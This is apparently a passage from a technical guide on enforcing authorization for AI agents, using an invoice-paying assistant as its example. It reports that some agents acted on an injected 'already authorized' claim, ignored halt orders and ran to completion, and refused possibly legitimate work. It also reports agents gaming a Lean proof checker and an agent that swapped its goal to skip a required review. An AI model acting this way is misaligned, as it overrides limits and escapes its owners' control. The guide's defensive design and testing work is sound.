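GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each withdrew in all 20 attempts, GPT-4o in 15 of 20, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11 of 20, for a total of 66 of 80. The total excludes a fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, because it failed to connect in most attempts. All five models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

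A smaller test added a claim to the system prompt that the owner had authorized the check. GPT-4o withdrew in all five attempts without the claim, but in only one of five with it. GPT-4o-mini still withdrew every time, as did the coding agent Claude Code in its two attempts. Five attempts are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a sentence can change what an agent does.

Munirathinam points out that GPT-4o may have behaved correctly, if the owner really had authorized the check. In that case the other agents refused legitimate work. If the claim was false, GPT-4o made four unauthorized attempts. The agents couldn't tell which was true, because they had only two conflicting pieces of text. The accounts assistant would be in the same position if an invoice included the words "already approved by your finance manager". The decision point looks for an approval of that payment in the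 company's records, so it doesn't have to judge whether the sentence is believable.

Milder notices had even less effect. When the notice was a warning that the agent should have passed on to its operator, no agent mentioned it in 100 attempts. Munirathinam also sent GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini an order to halt in the middle of a task. Both models always acknowledged the order when it arrived as a message in the conversation and never when it came at the end of a command's output, but all 40 runs continued to the end. Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested only with the order in the command output, stopped in 16 of 20 runs.

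In a simulated task with six models, a program that watched for the order to stop and ended the loop itself stopped all 120 runs. This result was almost certain because stopping no longer depended on the model. If the company ends the assistant's grant at noon, a message can explain why payments are failing, but the enforcement point must stop them.

### What to tell the agent

The authorization state belongs in a ledger outside the model. Choi and colleagues' results support this directly for two models and one kind of record. Applying it to stronger models is a safe inference, because a database can keep an exact record with very little computation. The ledger also needs an entry for each approved action that nobody has carried out yet. Without it, the €400 payment could be lost after a restart, as approved actions were in CrewAI, and the supplier would notice before anyone else did.

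The assistant needs only a small part of this record. After the refusal of the €400 payment, the enforcement point could give it this:

```
{
  "action": "pay invoice 2088 in full",
  "status": "not_paid",
  "reason": "approval_required",
  "request": "already_sent",
  "next_steps": [
    "continue_with_other_invoices",
    "tell_clerk_payment_is_waiting"
  ]
}
```

The reason comes from a fixed list, so the assistant doesn't have to interpret free text and nobody can hide an instruction in it. The next steps also come from a fixed list and depend on the reason. A listed step is a suggestion and gives no authority, so any call that follows goes through the usual check.

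Another of Choi and colleagues' tests provides part of the case for short reasons. The researchers gave three open models either the full ledger or only the evidence for one decision, which was the chain of grants that supported the permission or the grant that blocked it, marked as revoked or expired. All three models solved 16 of 16 pairs with the short evidence, compared with 13, 15 and 16 with the full ledger. The test doesn't measure reasoning, because the short evidence nearly gives away the answer, but an agent that has to act on a decision doesn't need to work out that decision itself.

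The case for listing permitted next steps rests on different evidence. In Kravchenko and colleagues' office scenarios, agents finished their tasks far more often when a refusal listed the ways to resolve it. AuthorizationBench's lower rate among agents that asked first is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Nobody has yet compared typed reasons and next steps with a plain refusal in a payment system, so a company should test both on its own tasks.

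When the manager approves, the assistant should get a new message stating the exact payment that is now ready, because it may no longer have the details. Deng and colleagues' prompt with a ledger is a reason to try this, though not proof that it works. Having the software resume the payment itself after a fresh decision would be more reliable, because the payment would not depend on the model retaining the details.

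The agent's own account of its authority should never determine whether an action is allowed. If the assistant reports that the manager has approved invoice 2088, the decision point can look for the approval and refuse if there is none. This rule will still apply as models improve and the measured error rates change, because even a model that never misremembers can receive a false claim, and it has no better way than GPT-4o had of telling whether the claim is true.

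The same applies to the assistant's end-of-day report. The assistant can write the summary for the clerk, but the list of what it paid, what is waiting and what the company refused should come from the ledger.

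## Writing the contract down and testing it

A report drawn from the ledger is only as accurate as the ledger's entries. For every payment, the company needs to record what the assistant proposed, which facts the decision point used, what decision it returned and what happened next. The company also needs tests that check whether the software follows the contract.

### The record for the €400 payment

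At 11:59 the bank has not replied and the grant has one minute left. The record might look like this, with invented identifiers:

```
{
  "record": "D-640",
  "action": {
    "agent": "accounts_assistant",
    "principal": "company",
    "operation": "pay_invoice",
    "invoice": "2088",
    "recipient": "S-117",
    "bank_account": "S-117/account-2",
    "amount": "400.00",
    "currency": "EUR",
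    "tool": "pay_supplier, version 3"
  },
  "grant": { "id": "G-7", "version": 2, "expires": "2026-10-31" },
  "approval": { "id": "A-31", "expires": "2026-10-07T17:00:00Z" },
  "policy": "sha256:9c1e...",
  "facts_used": {
    "evaluated_at": "2026-10-07T11:58:00Z",
    "global_stop": false,
    "grant_status": "active",
    "revocations_seen": 4070,
    "supplier_listed": true,
    "approval_status": "approved",
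    "daily_limit": "1000.00",
    "spent": "250.00",
    "reserved": "0.00"
  },
  "decision": { "value": "permit", "reason": "passed" },
  "obligations": [
    { "type": "report_result" },
    { "type": "execute_within", "value": "2026-10-07T11:58:30Z" }
  ],
  "outcome": {
    "status": "unknown",
    "bank_reference": "P-2088",
    "reserved": "400.00"
  }
}
```

The values under `facts_used` are those from just before the decision. By 11:59 the approval had been consumed and €400 had been reserved. Anyone who repeated the check with these later values would find no usable approval and wrongly conclude that the decision point should have refused.

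The software stores this record as three entries: the permit at 11:58:00, the sending at 11:58:01 and the timeout at 11:58:31. It adds an entry for each event and combines them when somebody asks for the record. It never edits an old entry, so Saha wants software to hide sensitive values when it first writes an entry. The example refers to the bank account by its place in the supplier list, so readers of the log don't see the account number.

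### How the record may change

| From | Event | To | Who may cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Only an approval is missing | Awaiting approval | Decision point |
| Proposed | The check finds a problem that no approval can fix | Denied | Decision point |
| Awaiting approval | Someone approves this exact payment | Approved | The finance manager or a named deputy |
| Awaiting approval | Someone refuses, or the deadline passes | Closed | The same people, or the clock |
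| Proposed or approved | A check finds every condition met and reserves the money | Permitted | Decision point |
| Permitted | The payment goes to the bank | Sent | Enforcement point |
| Permitted | The deadline passes or the grant ends before sending | Not sent | Enforcement point |
| Sent | The bank confirms or rejects the payment | Paid or rejected | Enforcement point, using the bank's answer |
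| Sent | The bank does not reply in time | Unknown | Enforcement point |
| Unknown | The bank or its statement settles the question | Paid or rejected | Enforcement point or a named member of staff |
| Grant active | Someone withdraws the grant | Grant revoked | A person with the right to revoke it |

The model does not appear in the last column. It can propose a payment but cannot move the proposal any further. The web version of AADP supports this by requiring separate credentials for two roles. An enforcement point uses one to request decisions and report results, and people use the other to approve payments, engage the global stop or reload the policy. If the assistant's software held both credentials, it could approve its own payments.

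Some moves must never happen:

| Forbidden move | What has to happen instead |
|---|---|
| Reactivating a revoked grant | The company issues a new grant |
| Retrying a payment whose outcome is unknown | The enforcement point asks the bank, and a new attempt needs proof that the old one had no effect, plus a new permit |
| Sending an approved payment without a new check | The decision point checks the payment again |
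| Reusing a consumed or expired approval | The manager approves again |
| Turning a denial into a permit under the same request number | The assistant makes a new request |
| Marking a completed payment as unpaid | The company records any refund as a separate action |

The simplest way to enforce both tables is to program the permitted moves and reject every other combination of state, event and actor, so that nobody has to think of every forbidden move. There are few enough combinations for a test program to try every one.

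### AADP's rules for reaching a decision

Saha's draft sets nine rules for the decision point. It may do its internal work in any order, as long as its behaviour matches these rules:

1. Check the global stop before looking up a policy, so that no policy can override it.
2. Refuse any action that no policy covers.
3. Require approval for an action in the "auto" class if nobody has registered a way to reverse it.
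4. Check the action's values against policy before asking a person to approve it.
5. Reserve nothing for a rehearsal.
6. Check every budget before reserving from any of them, and let no two requests reserve the same money.
7. If a check makes the approval requirement stricter, record which check did so.
8. Put a reversal through the same checks as any other action.
9. Save the record of a permit before returning the permit.

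Rule 9 requires the decision point to save the record before returning the permit. If it crashes between those steps, staff will find a recorded permit with no result and can investigate. If it returned the permit first, a crash could leave a payment with no record.

The company needs to decide how to apply rule 3 because the draft is inconsistent. Its abstract says an agent never carries out an irreversible action without a person, but the rule names only the "auto" class. AADP also has an "auto_capped" class for actions that may run automatically within a budget, and the €250 payment would belong there. Saha warns against treating an action as reversible when undoing it depends on someone outside the company's control, and a refund depends on the supplier. Every supplier payment would therefore need approval under the abstract's wording, while the rule's wording could let the €250 payment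 go ahead without it. The company should write its choice into the policy and test for it.

### Repeating an old decision

The same request can get a different answer an hour later because the assistant has spent money in between. AADP's requirement for consistent answers therefore covers everything the decision depends on:

answer = f(request, policy, authorization state, time)

A program can check this property by giving each stored record's contents to a separate copy of the decision point and comparing the new answer with the recorded one. A mismatch means the software has a fault or the record left out something that affected the decision.

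The program can also change a field that should not affect the decision. An AADP request has a `source` field that records whether a model, a scheduler or a person proposed the action. The caller fills it in, so the decision must not depend on it. If changing `llm` to `scheduler` turns a denial into a permit, an attacker could make the same change to get an action permitted.

To repeat a decision, an auditor needs the policy that was in force at the time. Suppose someone raises the approval threshold from €300 to €1,000 at 14:00, lets the assistant pay a €600 invoice, and restores the old threshold at 14:05. If the log contains only the decision, the auditor sees an unapproved payment and cannot tell whether the software failed or somebody changed the rule. AADP requires every entry to identify its policy, and the company must keep each old policy for as long as any entry refers to it. Saha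 recommends using a digest of the policy's contents as the identifier. The log then shows that the policy changed at 14:00 and changed back at 14:05. In Saha's reference implementation, this added about 0.02 milliseconds to a cycle of about half a millisecond, a figure he offers only as an order of magnitude.

The policy alone is not enough to re-derive a decision. The €450 payment failed because only €350 remained, and neither the request nor the policy contains that figure. Saha says a record meant for re-deriving a decision must also capture the authorization state, but his list of minimum fields has only the request, verdict, reason code, two approval levels, timestamp and a link between each result and its permit. A developer who followed only that list could produce a log that nobody can fully check. An auditor might rebuild the balance by adding up the day's earlier entries, but one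 missing entry would make every later balance wrong. Storing the balance with each decision avoids this, and comparing it with the rebuilt figure can reveal a missing entry.

### Checking permits, delegation and limits

To check that no payment happens without a valid permit, the program should start from the bank statement. A payment that bypassed the check would be missing from the company's log, so searching the log alone would not find it. Each payment on the statement should match one sending entry in the log, and each sending entry should match an earlier permit that was still valid.

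This comparison also catches false reports. Saha discloses that one experimental enforcement point reports a result when it receives the permit, before the action happens. Its log would show a successful payment even if the program crashed before contacting the bank.

A test program can check delegated authority by generating random grants and requesting narrower or wider versions of them. Any action allowed under a sub-agent's grant must also be allowed under its parent's. The program should also create several sub-agents under one parent and compare their combined budgets with the parent's remaining budget.

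For limits, it can recalculate the balance after every entry and check that:

spent + reserved ≤ limit

The reserved amount must also never fall below zero. Suppose the company has spent €250 and the software releases the €400 reservation twice. The reserved amount becomes −€400, and the program shows €1,150 available under a €1,000 limit. The reference implementation has a test for this fault.

### Requiring a proof for every call

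These tests can miss a fault in a case nobody tried. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which the agent must prove that each call respects the contract. A component called the Airlock holds the credentials, works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is valid. Proofs are in Lean, a formal language, and the agent can write them itself or use a separate prover.

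The contract includes a condition C that must always hold, and each tool has a model D of the states its call could lead to. If s is the state before the call and s′ a state during or after it, the agent must prove two statements for every s that fits what it can see:

- D allows at least one s′.
- C holds in every s′ that D allows.

Without the first statement, a model that allowed no outcomes would make the second trivially true.

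Suppose C is the daily limit of €1,000, the assistant has spent €250, and it wants to pay €400. Under the model, the total of spent and reserved money can either stay at €250 or rise to €650. Both are below the limit, so the proof is simple arithmetic. With the €450 payment that follows, the total could reach €1,100, so no valid proof exists.

The Airlock has to write the statement that the agent proves. If the agent wrote it, the agent could redefine a symbol to make the statement trivial and then supply a valid proof. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents exploited a Lean submission system this way.

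Proofs give the agent more freedom than a simple rule would. A limit of €600 a night could enforce a hotel budget of €2,000 for three nights, but it would block a plan of €900, €500 and €500, which costs €1,900. Under the proof system, the agent can book the first night if it proves that the total stays within budget. For the accounts assistant, proofs would add little, because an ordinary decision point can add up the payments and apply the exact limit. Proofs are more useful for conditions that no program can always evaluate by itself.

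The main theorem is that C holds from the start of the contract until it closes, even if the agent is malicious. With further assumptions, the protection extends from the records to the outside world. The full result rests on seven assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail in the accounts office |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A software fault lets a false proof through |
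| The tool models include every possible result | The bank charges a fee that the model omits |
| The contract starts in a valid state and the Airlock keeps it valid between calls | The Airlock's own routine lets a charge push the total over the limit |
| The Airlock runs exactly the call it checked | Something changes the amount after the check |
| The records describe the outside world correctly | A clerk pays from the same budget without recording it |
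| The conditions on the records give the protection the company wants | They limit the total but omit the supplier list |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | `http_request` can use the bank token |

For payments, Ciliberto and colleagues derive the connection between the records and the bank account from two inequalities that must hold for every payment:

amount charged ≤ limit given to the provider ≤ amount reserved

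The Airlock can guarantee the right-hand one by recording the reservation before it contacts the provider. The left-hand one depends on the provider. If the provider may exceed the limit by some tolerance, the Airlock has to reserve that extra amount too.

Revocation makes the proof harder. If the company can revoke the grant at any moment, the proof must cover a revocation just before the payment goes out. The proof can cover that case only if the payment routine checks the grant and sends the request in a single step.

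Ciliberto and colleagues checked their theorems in Lean but report no measurements of how often agents can find the proofs in time or what resources this would take. An agent that can't find a proof doesn't break any rules, but it leaves the invoice unpaid. So far, the system covers only one agent under one contract.

### Checking the subgoals an agent sets itself

A plan can exceed the task even when every call in it is allowed. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of an agent diagnosing a failed software release. The agent is allowed to select an unreviewed version, record a review, and direct production traffic to the selected version, but only if that version has been reviewed. After selecting an unreviewed version, the agent replaces its goal with "production responds" and drops the review. The paper's authorization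 mechanism rejects the new goal before the agent can direct any traffic.

The principal first approves the task in a structured form that lists permitted sequences of actions, forbidden states, limits, obligations and the condition for finishing. Whenever the agent creates, replaces or delegates a subgoal, it must submit evidence that the subgoal is no broader than its current authority. The central requirement is:

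K_new ⊆ K_parent ∩ K_task

K_new contains every sequence of actions the new subgoal could lead to, K_parent contains those its parent goal allows, and K_task contains those the approved task still allows after what has already happened. The subgoal also cannot use more resources than its parent or drop an unmet obligation. Completing the subgoals must satisfy the parent's finishing condition, so the agent cannot replace a goal with an easier one.

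The checker compares the evidence with the current policy and facts. If either has changed, the agent must get the subgoal authorized again. A second check happens immediately before each outside action.

The tests used 48 pairs of tasks, each with one version that stayed within its authority and one that drifted beyond it. No forbidden state occurred in the versions that drifted, and all the versions that stayed within their authority finished. A comparison method that checked only sequences of actions let every operation through in 11 cases, where the faults involved resources, outdated evidence or how separate subgoals were combined.

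These results show that the mechanism applies its rules correctly in the tested cases. The study started with structured tasks and didn't cover translating a person's words into that form, so the results don't show how the mechanism would handle ordinary requests. The safety guarantee assumes that every relevant action goes through the check, that the models of actions and plans are complete, and that one principal has approved one task. The procedure that always reaches an exact answer needs a finite set of possible states and actions.

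For three invoices, an ordinary check of each payment is enough. Checking subgoals would be more useful for a month-end close, where the assistant might plan for days and the order of the steps matters.

### A test list for the accounts assistant

The company can run these tests against a simulated bank that counts payments and can delay or lose its replies. Each test starts with an active grant and no spending that day, except where the table lists different conditions.

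| Case | Expected answer | What should be true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary €250 payment to an identified supplier | `permit` | The bank has paid once, and the ledger shows €250 as spent |
| The same payment, but the supplier's country is missing | `deny`, with a code for the missing fact | There is no payment and no approval request |
| Approved payments of €400 and €450 arrive together when €750 remains | One `permit` and one `deny` | Spent plus reserved is at most €1,000 |
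| The assistant tries the €400 payment at 17:01, after its approval has expired | `propose` | Nothing is reserved, and the old approval is still expired |
| The supplier's bank account changes after the manager approves | `propose` | The old approval cannot pay the new account |
| The company ends the grant after the permit but before sending | The enforcement point reports `not_attempted` | The bank has received nothing, and the €400 is available again |
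| The company ends the grant after sending, and the bank's reply is lost | A second attempt gets `deny` | The outcome is unknown, and the €400 is still reserved |
| The decision point is unreachable | None | There is no payment, the operator has an alert, and the log shows an outage |
| The same request arrives twice under one number | The same `permit` both times | There is one reservation and one payment |
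| A permit includes an obligation the enforcement point does not recognise | The enforcement point reports `not_attempted` | The bank has received nothing |
| The assistant has €350 left and tries to give a sub-agent €600 | `deny` | The sub-agent has no new grant, and the assistant's budget is unchanged |

The list includes payments that should go through because a system that refused every payment would pass tests that checked only for wrongful ones. The case with two simultaneous payments needs many runs with different delays, since faulty software may pass once by luck. The testers should also remove one safeguard at a time and check that a test fails. If removing the approval check changes no result, the list is missing a case.

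### Questions that need a person's judgement

Surapani and colleagues ask whose authority an agent is using, for what task, through which chain of delegation and with what evidence. In their view, a person should be able to delegate a limited task, see what the agent did with that authority, intervene while it is working and contest the result afterwards. Their review of 89 sources found few documented deployments in which every important action can be reliably traced to a person, kept within what that person delegated, and contested. For the accounts office, this leads to several questions that the test list does not answer:

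- Which person gave the assistant this authority, and did the company allow that person to give it?
- What caused the assistant to propose the payment, and was that source entitled to request it?
- Can someone who notices a problem stop the work in time?
- If a supplier or clerk disputes a payment, who has to answer, and can that person understand the record?
- Is the combined authority of all the company's agents acceptable?

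The record for the €400 payment does not show where the proposal came from, so no one can tell from it what caused the payment. A hidden instruction could make the assistant pay a false €250 invoice in a listed supplier's name, and the record would look the same as one for a legitimate payment. Surapani and colleagues therefore want the check to cover the origin of the information as well as the chain of delegation. The company could add a link to the clerk's original request, but someone would still have to decide which sources may request a payment.

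### What no check covers

Every case in the test list assumes that payments go through the enforcement point. If the assistant can send payments directly to the bank, a more detailed model does not solve the problem. Ciliberto and colleagues explain that a ledger omitting direct payments no longer describes the account. If the model includes them, a direct payment could exceed the limit during any call, so no call can be proved safe and the system refuses everything. In practice, the company has to remove the direct route.

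AADP also assumes that the enforcement point carries out the action it asked about. A compromised enforcement point could request permission to pay €40 and then pay €400. The log would look correct, and the company would find the difference only by checking the bank statement.

Wrong descriptions of effects can pass every test too. If the company does not know that the bank charges a fee, its simulated bank will leave out the fee. A few small payments through the real bank may reveal the error. For each remaining assumption, Ciliberto and colleagues suggest recording whether there is a proof, who has accepted responsibility, what reduces the risk, or whether the parties have agreed to accept the risk. The company could ask the bank to guarantee its fees, then check them against the statement each month.

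Finally, the policy may not match what the principal wanted. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. An agent could satisfy every condition and book a useless trip. Similarly, a supplier could bill one €870 order as three invoices of €290. If the policy applies the €300 threshold to each invoice, the assistant can pay all three without approval, even if the director meant it to apply to each order.

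Ciliberto and colleagues propose software that looks for such permitted but unwanted outcomes and shows them to the parties before they agree to a contract. They have not tested it. The accounts office can start by showing the director the three €290 invoices and asking what should happen. The director's answer should become the expected result in the test, because a result taken from the policy would repeat the policy's mistake.
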